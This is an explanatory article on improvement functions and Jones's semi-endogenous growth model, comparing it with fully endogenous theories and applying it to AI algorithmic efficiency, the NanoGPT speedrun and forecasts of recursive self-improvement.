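# Improvement functions and the semi-endogenous growth model of AI capability

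## What an improvement function is

An improvement function is a mathematical rule for how fast a technology gets better. It has two inputs: the research effort going into the technology at the moment, and the level the technology has already reached. With A for that level, R for research effort and t for time, the general form is

dA/dt = f(R, A)

The left-hand side is the rate at which A changes. The f on the right can be any function of the two inputs, and most of the disagreement in this field is about its shape.

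Economists built functions of this kind to explain why economies grow, and call them the ideas production function, the research production function, or the law of motion of technology. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) uses the first name, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the last for essentially the same equation. Both papers apply it to AI, where people are mainly interested in forecasting. AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, and Whitfill and Cunningham, researchers at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, write that they study this feedback to learn whether the growth of AI capabilities will speed up. Answering that question requires some account of how effort turns into progress.

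### Stocks, flows and elasticities

A is a stock, meaning it has a value at any instant. Its rate of change, dA/dt, is a flow, an amount per year. If all research stopped, A would keep its value and dA/dt would drop to zero. Research effort is also a flow, measured in researcher-hours per month, for example. Adding it up over the years gives cumulative research effort, which is a stock.

Growth can also be measured in absolute or percentage terms. A technology that goes from 1 to 2 in a year and one that goes from 100 to 101 have grown by the same absolute amount, but the first has grown by 100 percent and the second by 1 percent. For AI, the percentage rate, (dA/dt)/A, is usually more useful, because a 1 percent reduction in computing power saves the same share of the budget at any starting level. If dA/dt is constant, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises.

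Elasticities are the standard way to describe f without knowing its exact formula. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If a laboratory increases its research effort by 1 percent and its rate of improvement rises by 0.5 percent, the elasticity of the rate with respect to effort is 0.5. The percentages compound over larger changes, so doubling the effort multiplies the rate by 2 to the power 0.5, or about 1.41, and doubling the rate takes four times the effort.

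An elasticity is the slope of a curve on logarithmic axes, where each doubling takes up the same length. When the laboratory's rate of improvement is plotted against its effort on these axes, the line rises half a doubling for each doubling of effort, so the elasticity is 0.5. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define the term the same way in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and note that a power function has the same slope everywhere. For other functions the slope can vary along the curve, so an elasticity of 0.5 today may be 0.3 in two years.

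### Efficiency and capability

In most of the AI literature, A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If half the compute is now enough to reach the same performance, A has doubled. OpenAI used an early version of this measure for image recognition, tracking the compute needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012. That compute fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

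Capability, C, is what a trained model can do. One common score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single number. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced another score, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is how long a human typically takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

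In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, capability depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute. A company that discovers nothing new can therefore still get a more capable model with the same algorithmic efficiency by paying for a bigger training run.

Most models track efficiency, largely because it has a usable unit. Twice the efficiency means half the compute for the same result. The meaning of twice the capability is much less clear. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one index point above Opus 4.7, and there is no obvious way to convert that gap to a percentage. Cunningham and colleagues have to take the exponential of the index before they can compute an elasticity, and the size of the elasticity depends on that choice.

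Ord (2026) gives another reason in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Once AI does the research, greater efficiency directly increases labour, because halving the compute each AI researcher needs allows twice as many to run on the same chips. The drawback, he says, is that such a model describes an explosion of efficiency and leaves the explosion of intelligence unmodelled.

### The case of GPT-2

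GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019. Developers score such models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict the next word of a text, and later teams can ask how little compute they need to reach the same loss. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest on this question, programmers race to train a model of the smallest GPT-2 size to a fixed loss on eight chips of the same type. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31.

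The figure for 2019 to 2026 depends heavily on what one counts. Whitfill's estimate, which METR cites, is a 707-fold fall in training time on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues use this as a simple reading of A, so that if A was 1 in 2019, it is about 700 now. But part of the gain comes from getting more operations per second out of the same chips, for instance by using less precise arithmetic. Counting only the operations, which is closer to the strict definition, gives a far smaller number. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds an improvement of about 1.6 times a year, or roughly 30-fold over the period. Adding the gains from better training data and better use of it raises this to about 300-fold, though he regards that extra factor as hard to interpret.

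The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), puts the cost of matching GPT-2 at about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, a 600-fold drop. This overstates the rise in A because chips also got cheaper. Gundlach estimates that the price of an operation fell about tenfold between 2019 and 2024.

Estimates based on many models are not much more precise. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could shift some estimates by close to an order of magnitude. A single number for A is also a simplification, since the gains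 from new algorithms seem to depend on the scale at which developers use them.

### Two questions about effort

Estimating an improvement function requires both a history of A and a record of how much effort produced each gain. From the function, one can then tell how much improvement more effort would produce now, and whether past success makes the next step harder or easier.

The speedrun gives rough evidence on both. For a later note, METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors and concluded that a further 1 percent improvement takes around 16 hours of skilled work, or very roughly $2,500. That estimate is for a little more effort at the current margin. We can't use it to predict what would happen if twice as many people joined in at once, since some of them would presumably pursue the same ideas.

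Both the effort behind each record and the average percentage gain seem to have stayed about level since January 2025, which suggests that the steps are not getting harder. METR's researchers were somewhat surprised, as they would have expected the effort to rise. The evidence is thin, consisting of the two interviews and a language model's guesses at the hours behind each record, which METR itself calls very speculative. The contestants' hours also exclude the work that went into ideas they borrowed. By METR's classification, ideas imported directly from papers and software libraries account for a factor of 6.7 in the 31-fold speedup, and ideas invented in the contest for only 1.6. Borrowing was heaviest in the early records, so this matters less for the period since January 2025, when about a third of the records rested on new inventions.

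### Three futures under constant effort

Three toy functions, with effort held constant forever, illustrate how much the second question matters. In the first, dA/dt is a constant. In the second it is proportional to A, and in the third to A squared. In each case A starts at 1, and the constants are set so that the first doubling takes exactly one year.

| Time elapsed | Next doubling harder (dA/dt constant) | Equally hard (dA/dt proportional to A) | Easier (dA/dt proportional to A²) |
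|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 years | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1.75 years | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 2 years | 3 | 4 | no finite value |
| 10 years | 11 | 1,024 | – |

After one year, A is the same for all three technologies. After two years, the third technology's A becomes infinite. After ten years, the first technology is 11 times better than at the start, and the second is about a thousand times better.

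This follows from the doubling times, which in the first case are 1 year, 2 years, 4 years, 8 years, and so on. Progress never stops and looks steady in absolute terms, but each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before. In the second case, every doubling takes a year. In the third, the doublings take 1 year, 6 months, 3 months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

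The elasticity of dA/dt to A is 0 in the first function, 1 in the second and 2 in the third. Cunningham and colleagues sort growth into the same three regimes. If the elasticity is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises ("fizzling out"). If it is exactly 1, the rate stays constant. If it is above 1, the rate keeps rising, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

The third curve is a hyperbola, which passes every finite level before a fixed date. This is called a finite-time singularity. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* recounts that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is still finite. The singularity is a property of the equation, and Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models expects it to happen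 in reality. The usual interpretation is that some limit takes over first, although the curve may fit well over a very large range before then.

Constant effort is a thought experiment. Actual research effort in AI has grown fast, and rapidly growing effort can produce a steady exponential rise in A even when each step is harder than the last. So we cannot tell from the smooth record of past progress alone which of the three functions describes AI progress.

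### Notation

Most papers assume that dA/dt is proportional to R^λ · A^(1−β), so both elasticities are constant. The symbols vary from paper to paper.

| Symbol | Meaning | Other usage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Algorithmic efficiency | Ord first introduces A as a measure of cognitive capability |
| R | Research effort: human researchers, AI researchers and computing power combined into one quantity | L in Ord, E in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* |
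| C | Capability, as scored by an index or a time horizon | Ord uses C for compute; for Tadepalli "capability" is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform |
| λ | Duplication parameter: the elasticity of dA/dt to R | |
| β | Difficulty parameter: the elasticity of dA/dt to A is 1−β | Many papers write φ for 1−β |
| r | Return to research, λ/β: how many times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort | Ord uses r for the exponent on A |

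λ belongs to the question of what more effort buys now. It falls below 1 when parallel researchers repeat or obstruct one another's work. β belongs to the question of whether the next step is harder. It is 1 in the first toy function, 0 in the second and −1 in the third, and the ratio r makes sense as a return only when β is above 0.

The symbol r can mean either the ratio λ/β or Ord's exponent, which equals 1+λ−β when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, the ratio is 1.25 and Ord's exponent is 1.1. Both exceed 1 when λ exceeds β, so either can be used to tell whether growth accelerates, but their values are not interchangeable.

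## The semi-endogenous form and its two elasticities

Most models of AI progress borrow their improvement function from an equation that Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed to repair an earlier family of economic models. In those models, an economy that permanently raised its research effort would grow permanently faster. The history of the industrialised economies contradicted this. In a companion article, Jones (1995) pointed out that the number of scientists and engineers doing research had grown exponentially, while economic growth rates had shown no such rise. His modified equation is

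dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

In economics, A usually stands for the stock of ideas or the productivity they bring, and R for the number of researchers.

### What each term does

The constant δ only sets the scale. If a laboratory counts effort in days instead of hours, or measures efficiency relative to a 2012 model instead of a 2019 one, δ changes but the two exponents stay the same.

The duplication parameter λ reflects how much researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes", and it keeps λ below 1. With λ at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in researchers raises the rate of improvement only tenfold.

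The amount of effective research an organisation does therefore depends on how it spreads its effort over time. Ten researchers working for ten years and a hundred working for one year both put in a hundred researcher-years. But with λ at 0.5 and everything else equal, the small team does about three times as much effective research (√10 × 10 ≈ 32, against √100 × 1 = 10).

The difficulty parameter β combines two opposing forces. Researchers tend to find easy ideas first. In AI, as Tadepalli notes, they have already removed duplicated text from training data and corrected the balance between model size and amount of data, and nobody can make those discoveries again. But old ideas also help people find new ones. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, gained more from ideas in existing papers and software than from their own inventions. β is the net effect, so a value of 0.5 could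 mean that both forces are weak or that both are strong.

"Harder" can also refer to either absolute or percentage steps. If β is between 0 and 1, each absolute step gets easier as A rises, but each percentage step gets harder. With β at 0.5, quadrupling A doubles dA/dt but halves the percentage growth rate. If β is above 1, the absolute steps get harder too. This seems to be true of the US economy, since Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives a rough β of 3 for it, assuming that λ is 1.

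### From the equation to a growth rate

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, g_A:

g_A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

More effort raises the growth rate, with elasticity λ, and a higher A lowers it, with elasticity β. With effort fixed, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

Economists usually look next for a balanced growth path, on which every quantity grows at its own constant rate. Since g_A is constant on such a path, the right-hand side of the equation has to be constant as well. A 1 percent rise in R raises R^λ by about λ percent, so if effort grows at the rate g_R, then R^λ grows at the rate λg_R. By the same reasoning, A^(−β) shrinks at the rate βg_A. The product of the two stays constant only if these rates cancel out:

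λ g_R = β g_A

g_A = (λ/β) g_R = r g_R

If research effort grows by 20 percent a year and the return to research, r, is 1.5, then efficiency grows by 30 percent a year. This rate does not depend on δ. A new tool that permanently doubled δ would put A on a higher path, but A would eventually grow at the same rate as before.

Other paths approach this one. If A is growing faster than r times g_R, then A^β rises faster than R^λ and its growth slows. If A is growing more slowly, R^λ rises faster than A^β and its growth speeds up. On the balanced path, growing effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty.

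### Progress with constant effort

To see what happens when effort doesn't grow, it helps to solve the equation for A. Moving the A terms to the left gives

A^(β−1) dA/dt = δ R^λ

The left-hand side is the rate of change of A^β, divided by β. So A^β rises at the rate βδR^λ, whatever level A has reached, and adding up these increases from a starting level A0 gives

A^β = A0^β + βδ ∫ R^λ dt

Jones calls the integral the cumulative amount of effective research. It adds up R^λ instead of R to account for duplication at each moment. The formula holds for any history of effort.

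With constant effort, the integral grows linearly, and so does A^β. A therefore has no ceiling, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. For example, if β is 0.5 and A initially grows by 20 percent a year, then after 10 years A is 4 times its starting level and growing by 10 percent a year. After 30 years it is 16 times its starting level and growing by 5 percent, and after 100 years it is 121 times its starting level and growing by less than 2 percent. Each doubling of A takes 2^β (about 1.41) times as long as the one before. If β were 1, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, as in the toy function with constant dA/dt.

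The ratio r does not cover every way of doubling cumulative effort. When effort grows exponentially, cumulative effort doubles whenever effort does, and A then doubles r times. But a laboratory that doubles its cumulative effort by keeping the same team on for longer adds no duplication, so in the long run A doubles 1/β times, which is more than r = λ/β if λ is below 1.

### A tenfold rise in effort

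Suppose that λ and β are both 0.5 and that effort grows by 20 percent a year, continuously compounded. Then r is 1 and A also grows by 20 percent a year. Now suppose that effort suddenly jumps tenfold, then keeps growing by 20 percent a year from its new level.

The growth rate of A immediately rises by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2, to 63 percent. As A rises above its old path, each further percentage gain becomes harder, so the growth rate falls. It is back at 20 percent once A^0.5 is about 3.2 times higher than on the old path, matching the jump in R^0.5. A is then ten times higher than it would have been without the extra effort, and it stays ten times higher.

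With β at 1 and everything else the same, r is 0.5, so A grows by only 10 percent a year before the jump. The growth rate again rises by a factor of 3.2, because that factor depends on λ alone. But A has to reach only 3.2 times its old path to cancel out the extra effort.

| Time since the jump | Growth rate (β = 0.5) | A relative to old path (β = 0.5) | Growth rate (β = 1) | A relative to old path (β = 1) |
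|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 20% | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| Just after | 63% | 1 | 32% | 1 |
| 5 years | 34% | 3.4 | 17% | 1.9 |
| 10 years | 27% | 5.6 | 13% | 2.4 |
| 20 years | 22% | 8.2 | 11% | 2.9 |
| Long run | 20% | 10 | 10% | 3.2 |

In general, multiplying effort by ten multiplies A by 10^r in the long run. Economists call this a level effect because A ends up on a higher path that grows at the same rate as the old one. A growth effect is a lasting change in A's growth rate, which in this model requires a lasting change in the growth rate of effort. With r at 1, if effort grew by 30 percent a year instead of 20, A would eventually grow by 30 percent a year too.

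For some time the two can be hard to tell apart. Ten years after the jump, A is still growing a third faster than before in both versions of the example. Jones derives a formula for how long it takes until half of the extra growth has gone:

half-life = ln(1 + g*/g0) / (β g*)

Here g0 is the growth rate just after the change and g* is the rate on the balanced path. In the example the half-life is a little under three years for both values of β, because βg* equals λg_R, which is the same in both. For whole economies the fade can take far longer. Jones considers an economy growing by 2 percent a year, with a balanced rate of 1 percent. The half-life is 14 years if β is 3. If β is 0.2, which is his figure for computer chips, the half-life is 203 years, so long that the level effect is, for most practical purposes, faster growth.

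### Why the theory is only "semi" endogenous

Economists call a quantity endogenous if their model explains it, and exogenous if they take it as given. Growth is endogenous in this model because A rises only when people do research. But the long-run growth rate of A is r times the growth rate of effort, which the equation does not determine. Jones concluded that the long-run rate depends only on parameters that economists usually treat as exogenous, including population growth.

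In Jones's 2021 version of the model, a fixed share of the population works in research, so the number of researchers grows as fast as the population. Ideas are nonrival, meaning any number of people can use the same one at once. A million workers need a million computers, but their spreadsheet program has to be written only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person, so a larger population makes everyone richer by producing more ideas. In the long run, income per person grows at γ times the rate of population growth, where γ is r multiplied by the elasticity of output to ideas.

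Policy can therefore do little to change the long-run growth rate. If a government doubles the share of people in research, perhaps with subsidies, it gets a level effect, and it can't keep doubling the share because the limit is 100 percent. Better education has a similar limit. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 percent more productive and everyone gets 20 years of it, researchers' productivity rises only by a fixed amount. For education to replace population growth, Jones argues, a child whose parents had twice the human capital would have to learn twice as much per hour at school, and he sees essentially no evidence for that.

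The theory needs a source of exponential growth and assumes that population provides it. Jones defends this assumption by arguing that population growth is a historical fact, and that people, like dividing cells, reproduce in proportion to their number, while nothing comparable holds for schooling or ideas. This is a good reason to think that a population can grow exponentially, but not that it will, and his forecasts depend heavily on whether it does.

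The relevant population is also that of all the countries producing the ideas, not just one. Luxembourg and Singapore grow mostly on ideas from elsewhere, so comparing each country's growth with its own number of researchers would be a poor test of the theory. Population matters in this model only because people supply the research effort, an assumption that AI systems capable of doing research would undermine.

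### Past growth and the likely slowdown

Income per person in the United States has grown by around 2 percent a year for 150 years. If the long-run rate depends on population growth, one might expect population growth to account for most of this. Jones finds that since 1950 it has accounted for only a small part:

| Source of growth in US income per person since 1950 | Percentage points per year |
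|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better allocation of people and resources | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

All of these except population growth are level effects, which together make up more than 80 percent of the total. They have kept growth above its long-run rate for decades, much as in the years after the jump in the worked example. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, had already used rising education and research intensity to argue that the US economy was far from its steady state.

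None of the level effects can continue forever. Average schooling rose from about 7 years for Americans born in the 1880s to almost 14 for those born in the 1970s, and has since levelled off. The share of people in work or in research can't exceed 100 percent, and once an economy has put its people and resources to their best use, it can't gain any more by reallocating them. If only population growth remains, income per person will grow by about 0.3 percent a year instead of 2 percent.

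Jones describes the calculation behind the 0.3 figure as back-of-the-envelope, and some of its inputs are uncertain. The 0.3 points for better allocation come mainly from a study of falling discrimination against women and Black Americans, but other research found that allocation within US manufacturing had got worse. The split between population and research share matters more for the forecast. After subtracting everything else, Jones has 1 percentage point of growth from new ideas, which he divides between the two by setting γ to one third and assuming that the labour force grows by 1 percent a year.

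If γ were 1, population growth would explain the whole percentage point, and long-run growth would be 1 percent a year. That value is plausible. Jones cites two studies of how migrants affected the places where they settled, which put γ between 0.7 and 1.3. He suspects, though, that such regional estimates partly reflect activity moving from one region to another. The model implies a slowdown either way, but the size of the slowdown is quite uncertain.

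Part of the slowdown may have begun. The number of researchers in the United States grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003, and by 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, growth fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. If these lower rates are permanent, long-run economic growth would fall in the same proportion, by roughly a third. Including China and Russia removes most of the decline, but it is unclear how much of China's research has extended the frontier rather than catching up with it.

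A shrinking population would be worse. With constant effort, A grows without limit, but if effort declines exponentially, the integral of R^λ converges to a finite number and so does A. Suppose λ is 1, β is 3, A is growing by 1 percent a year, and the number of researchers starts to fall by 1 percent a year. By Jones's formula, A would level off about 59 percent above its current level. Leaving immigration aside, birth rates in the rich countries as a group are already low enough that their populations would shrink in the long run.

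There are also reasons to expect more growth than this. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people work as researchers, and many talented people never get the chance. In 2016, women made up less than 12 percent of US inventors. Jones estimates that if the number of researchers tripled as China, India and other countries developed, incomes would eventually be 1.44 times as high, or 1.91 times as high if it rose sevenfold. These too are level effects, but spread over a century they could add a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth. He is also optimistic because AI might take over part of the research.

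### Why r is easier to measure than λ or β

On a balanced path, the ratio of the growth rates of A and R gives r, but it doesn't determine λ and β separately. If both A and R grow by 20 percent a year, r must be 1, but λ and β could both be 0.3 or both be 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call using this ratio the naive method and consider it good enough for rough estimates. It can mislead when the technology is not on a balanced path, especially if λ is small.

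A sudden jump in effort, like the one in the worked example, would separate the two parameters. The immediate change in the growth rate would give λ, and the lasting gain in A would then give r and therefore β. When effort grows smoothly, the parameters can't be separated this way. Erdil and colleagues show that even with perfect data, solving for λ, β and δ requires at least four readings of A, along with the effort between them. They also report that with real, noisy data, often no measure of effort fits significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0). This probably reflects poor data more than useless research.

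β has a further problem, which is that its value depends on the scale chosen for A. Suppose one economist tracks efficiency, A, and another tracks its square, B = A². B grows twice as fast as A in percentage terms, so the second economist's equation is

g_B = 2δ R^λ B^(−β/2)

Her β is half her colleague's, but the two agree on everything observable, such as how much compute it took to match GPT-2 in a given year, so no one could tell from data which β is right.

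The ratio λ/β changes too, and is twice as large for B as for A. So r is only meaningful for a quantity that people measure. Tadepalli uses efficiency. The level of technology in his model has no natural units, so the data can't determine β on its own. They can determine the return for efficiency, and both economists would calculate the same value for it whichever scale they used for technology.

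Defining A as the inverse of training compute fixes the scale for efficiency, but capability scores have no equivalent convention. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing whichever of a measure, its logarithm or its exponential should eventually grow exponentially when effort does. This rules out many scales but leaves more than one, because if A grows exponentially, so does A squared.

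## How fully endogenous growth differs

Jones's equation contains the models he wanted to repair as a special case. With β at 0 it becomes

dA/dt = δ R^λ A

g_A = δ R^λ

The level of A no longer affects the growth rate, so constant research effort produces exponential growth forever. A lasting rise in effort permanently raises the growth rate, whereas semi-endogenous theory predicts only a level effect. With λ at 0.5, for example, quadrupling research effort doubles the growth rate for good.

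### Romer's assumption

Paul Romer published the best-known model of this kind in 1990, in *Endogenous Technological Change*. His A is the number of designs for new goods, his R is the human capital of the people doing research, and λ is 1. A patent stops competitors from selling an inventor's widget, but they can still study its design, so each new design makes all later research more productive. An engineer today gets more done than an equally educated engineer did a century ago, because a hundred more years of problems have been solved. With β set to 0, doubling the number of designs doubles each researcher's productivity.

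Romer acknowledged that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model." It depends on exact proportionality, which he chose partly because it simplified the algebra and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were running out. If they did run out, people would move from research into manufacturing and growth would slow. He regarded this as an empirical question that his kind of theory could not resolve.

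Aghion and Howitt (1992) derived the same equation from a different model, in which each innovation replaces a product with one that is better by a fixed percentage, so a steady flow of innovations produces steady percentage growth. In the AK model, growth doesn't depend on research. Output is proportional to a broad stock of capital, so an economy that invests a constant share of its output grows at a constant rate.

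### The missing scale effect

Jones's objection starts from the equation's implication that, if β is 0, the growth rate changes only when research effort changes. Economists call this a scale effect because a larger population with the same share of people in research has more researchers, so its economy should grow faster. If the population grows exponentially, the growth rate of income per person should also rise exponentially.

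The next premise is that research effort rose. Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, report that the number of American scientists and engineers in research has grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s. With λ at 1, economic growth should have increased fivefold. Even with λ at 0.5, it should have more than doubled, from 2 percent a year to about 4.5 percent.

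The last premise is that growth did not speed up, either in output per person or in total factor productivity, which is output adjusted for the labour and capital used. If all three premises hold, β can't be 0 for the economy as a whole. Ha and Howitt reject semi-endogenous theory, but they agree that these facts refute Romer's model and other models of its time. The equation could still fit these facts if λ were close to 0, but then research would hardly affect growth, which defeats the purpose of the theory.

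Scale effects seem to fit older history better. Kremer (1993) found that the evidence from a million years BC up to the twentieth century fits a growth rate that rises with population. But Jones (1998), in *Growth*, points out that Kremer also showed that the same evidence fits the semi-endogenous model.

### Exact assumptions on both sides

Another objection to fully endogenous growth is that it requires β to be exactly 0. If β is slightly positive, growth under constant effort slows toward zero, and if it is slightly negative, A becomes infinite at a finite date. Economists call this a knife-edge assumption.

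How much this matters depends on the time horizon. With constant effort and a positive β, the growth rate halves after 1/(β g0) years, where g0 is the initial growth rate. For an economy growing by 2 percent a year with a β of 0.05, that is 1,000 years. With a β of −0.05, the singularity is also 1,000 years away. Over a century, then, β = 0 would approximate either case well. Romer similarly noted that assumptions about the far future hardly affected the questions he was asking. The approximation becomes inaccurate sooner for fast-moving technologies. If efficiency doubles every year, a β of 0.05 halves the growth rate in about 29 years.

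Defenders of β = 0 can also reply that semi-endogenous theory has a knife edge of its own. Permanent exponential growth requires some quantity that grows in exact proportion to its own size. In Romer's model that quantity is ideas, and in Jones's it is population, which can grow this way but may not keep doing so.

### Spreading research over more products

In the 1990s, several economists looked for a way to keep β at 0 without the scale effect. Young (1995), in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, argued that a bigger market may lead to more kinds of product instead of faster improvement in each. In one of his examples, consumers benefit from having more types of contraceptive, but if every type needs its own research, total research can rise without raising the growth rate. Peretto, Dinopoulos and Thompson, and Howitt developed similar models in 1998 and 1999. Economists often call these second-generation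 or Schumpeterian models.

With Q for the number of products, the growth rate of a typical product's quality is

g_A = δ (R/Q)^λ

Suppose a country has 1,000 researchers working on 10 products, or 100 on each. If its population doubles, it has 2,000 researchers and 20 products, still with 100 researchers on each, and growth stays the same. If the government instead doubles the share of people in research, each product gets 200 researchers, and growth is permanently 2^λ times as fast.

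In these models, unlike in semi-endogenous ones, policy can change the long-run growth rate, and growth can continue without a growing population. They also make two testable predictions. Productivity growth should be steady as long as the share of resources going to research is steady, and a constant number of researchers working on a single product should improve it by a constant percentage each year.

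Jones showed how much this depends on the number of products growing at the right speed. Suppose Q is proportional to L^κ, where L is the population. Jones calls this exponent β, but it is unrelated to the difficulty parameter. If the population grows and the share of people in research stays constant, the long-run outcomes are as follows.

| β | κ | Growth of income per person in the long run |
|---|---|---|
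| 0 | below 1 | Keeps rising, as in Romer's model |
| 0 | exactly 1 | Depends on the share of people in research, plus a gain from new products |
| 0 | above 1 | Improvement of each product fades out; the rest is proportional to population growth |
| above 0 | any value | Proportional to population growth |

The second-generation result appears in only one row and requires two exact values at once. Peretto cites a large literature in which product variety and population grow together, which gives some support for κ = 1. Ha and Howitt think the need for exact values can count in a theory's favor, because it leaves fewer free parameters and makes the theory easier to refute, so the theory deserves credit if it still fits the data.

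The name "growth without scale effects" is a little misleading. In these models a larger population still makes people richer, because it brings more variety. The scale effect is on the level of income rather than its growth rate, as in Jones's theory.

### Research on single products and firms

If the second generation is right, we can't learn much about β from totals for the whole economy, because total research effort could rise while effort per product stays constant. This is why Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research on single products and firms. They divided the percentage growth rate by the number of researchers and called the result research productivity, which should stay constant if β is 0 and λ is 1, but fall as the technology improves if β is above 0.

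Most of their data on effort were in dollars, which they converted into "effective researchers" by dividing by the wages of highly educated workers. The conversion matters because in some fully endogenous models, each dollar of research raises A by a fixed amount. Output grows with A, so a constant share of output buys more and more research, and growth is exponential. In such an economy, percentage growth per dollar would fall even though a constant number of people could sustain a constant growth rate. Wages rise along with A, so dividing by them removes this misleading decline.

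Research productivity fell almost everywhere Bloom and colleagues looked:

| Case | Average annual fall in research productivity |
|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 6.8% |
| Seed yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | about 5% |
| Deaths from cancer and heart disease | about 5% |
| Listed US firms | about 10% |
| US economy since the 1930s | 5.1% |

Chips are the clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a steady growth rate of 35 percent a year, while research effort rose 18-fold. If β had been 0 and λ 1, growth would have become 18 times as fast. Estimates of the rise in research effort across the industry range from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which spending one counts. The rise for Intel alone is 347-fold, but this mostly reflects the company's own growth, since it did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971.

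The data on firms are of lower quality than the case studies, and the firms differ a lot, but research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of them. Across the whole economy, research effort rose 23-fold while productivity growth fell by a little less than half, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. This is evidence against the possibility that each product runs out of improvements while new products keep growth going, because in that case a constant amount of total research should still produce steady growth.

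In his 2021 review, Jones converts some of these results into values of β, with λ at 1. Besides the 0.2 for chips and 3 for the US economy mentioned earlier, he gets 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. Chips have a much lower β than these crops, but their research productivity fell faster because it falls at the rate βg_A and chips improved extremely fast. Each doubling of chip density made the next one about 15 percent harder (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15), while each doubling of US productivity made the next one eight times harder. A λ below 1 would shrink all the estimates of β by the same proportion but would not bring any to 0.

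One objection, from a comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* series, is that percentage growth need not be the benchmark. This is a fair criticism of the title "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" In absolute terms, a chip researcher today adds far more transistors than one did in 1971, and Bloom and colleagues admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be more accurate. But the objection doesn't weaken the test, since β = 0 is a claim about percentage growth.

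Defenders of the second generation have a better reply, I think one about where a product begins and ends.

 

The chip industry makes many kinds of chip and a seed company sells many varieties, so researchers per product may have risen by less than the totals suggest. But this would explain an 18-fold rise in effort only if the number of separate research lines behind Moore's Law had also risen about 18-fold.

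### Tests that favour the second generation

Ha and Howitt (2007) compared the two theories using US data from 1950 to 2000. In semi-endogenous theory, long-run productivity growth depends on the growth rate of research effort. The number of research workers in the five largest industrial countries kept rising, but its growth rate fell by more than two-thirds. The theory implies that productivity growth should eventually have fallen too, yet it averaged 1.4 percent a year with no significant trend. Second-generation fully endogenous theory predicts steady growth when research spending is a steady share of GDP, and that share stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent in the US from 1957 to 2000.

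They then tested for cointegration, which means that two drifting series keep a stable relationship in the long run. They found this relationship between research spending and GDP, but not between research effort and productivity. They also fitted both theories to the early part of the data and forecast the rest. The semi-endogenous forecasts had almost twice the average error, because they kept predicting a slowdown while growth was picking up.

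Ha and Howitt write that none of their tests is decisive. Neither theory fitted the full period much better than a straight line did. When they left out space and defence research, the trends favoured semi-endogenous theory instead, although the forecasts and most of the cointegration results did not change. They think leaving this research out is a mistake, since military research did much to create the computer industry. They also write that very slow adjustment could explain the failures of semi-endogenous theory, but that its long-run predictions would then have little relevance for policy.

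The data also stop in 2000. The semi-endogenous forecasts had been too low, and US productivity growth has been slower since about 2003. Economists disagree about how much of this slowdown is temporary, so it is only weak evidence for semi-endogenous theory.

Later tests disagree. Saunoris (2011), in *An empirical note on R & D growth models with regional implications*, again found support for the second generation, using US data from 1960 to 2007. Herzer argues that such tests can wrongly classify the research share as stable if they allow for too few time lags. His own tests avoid this problem and strongly favour semi-endogenous growth.

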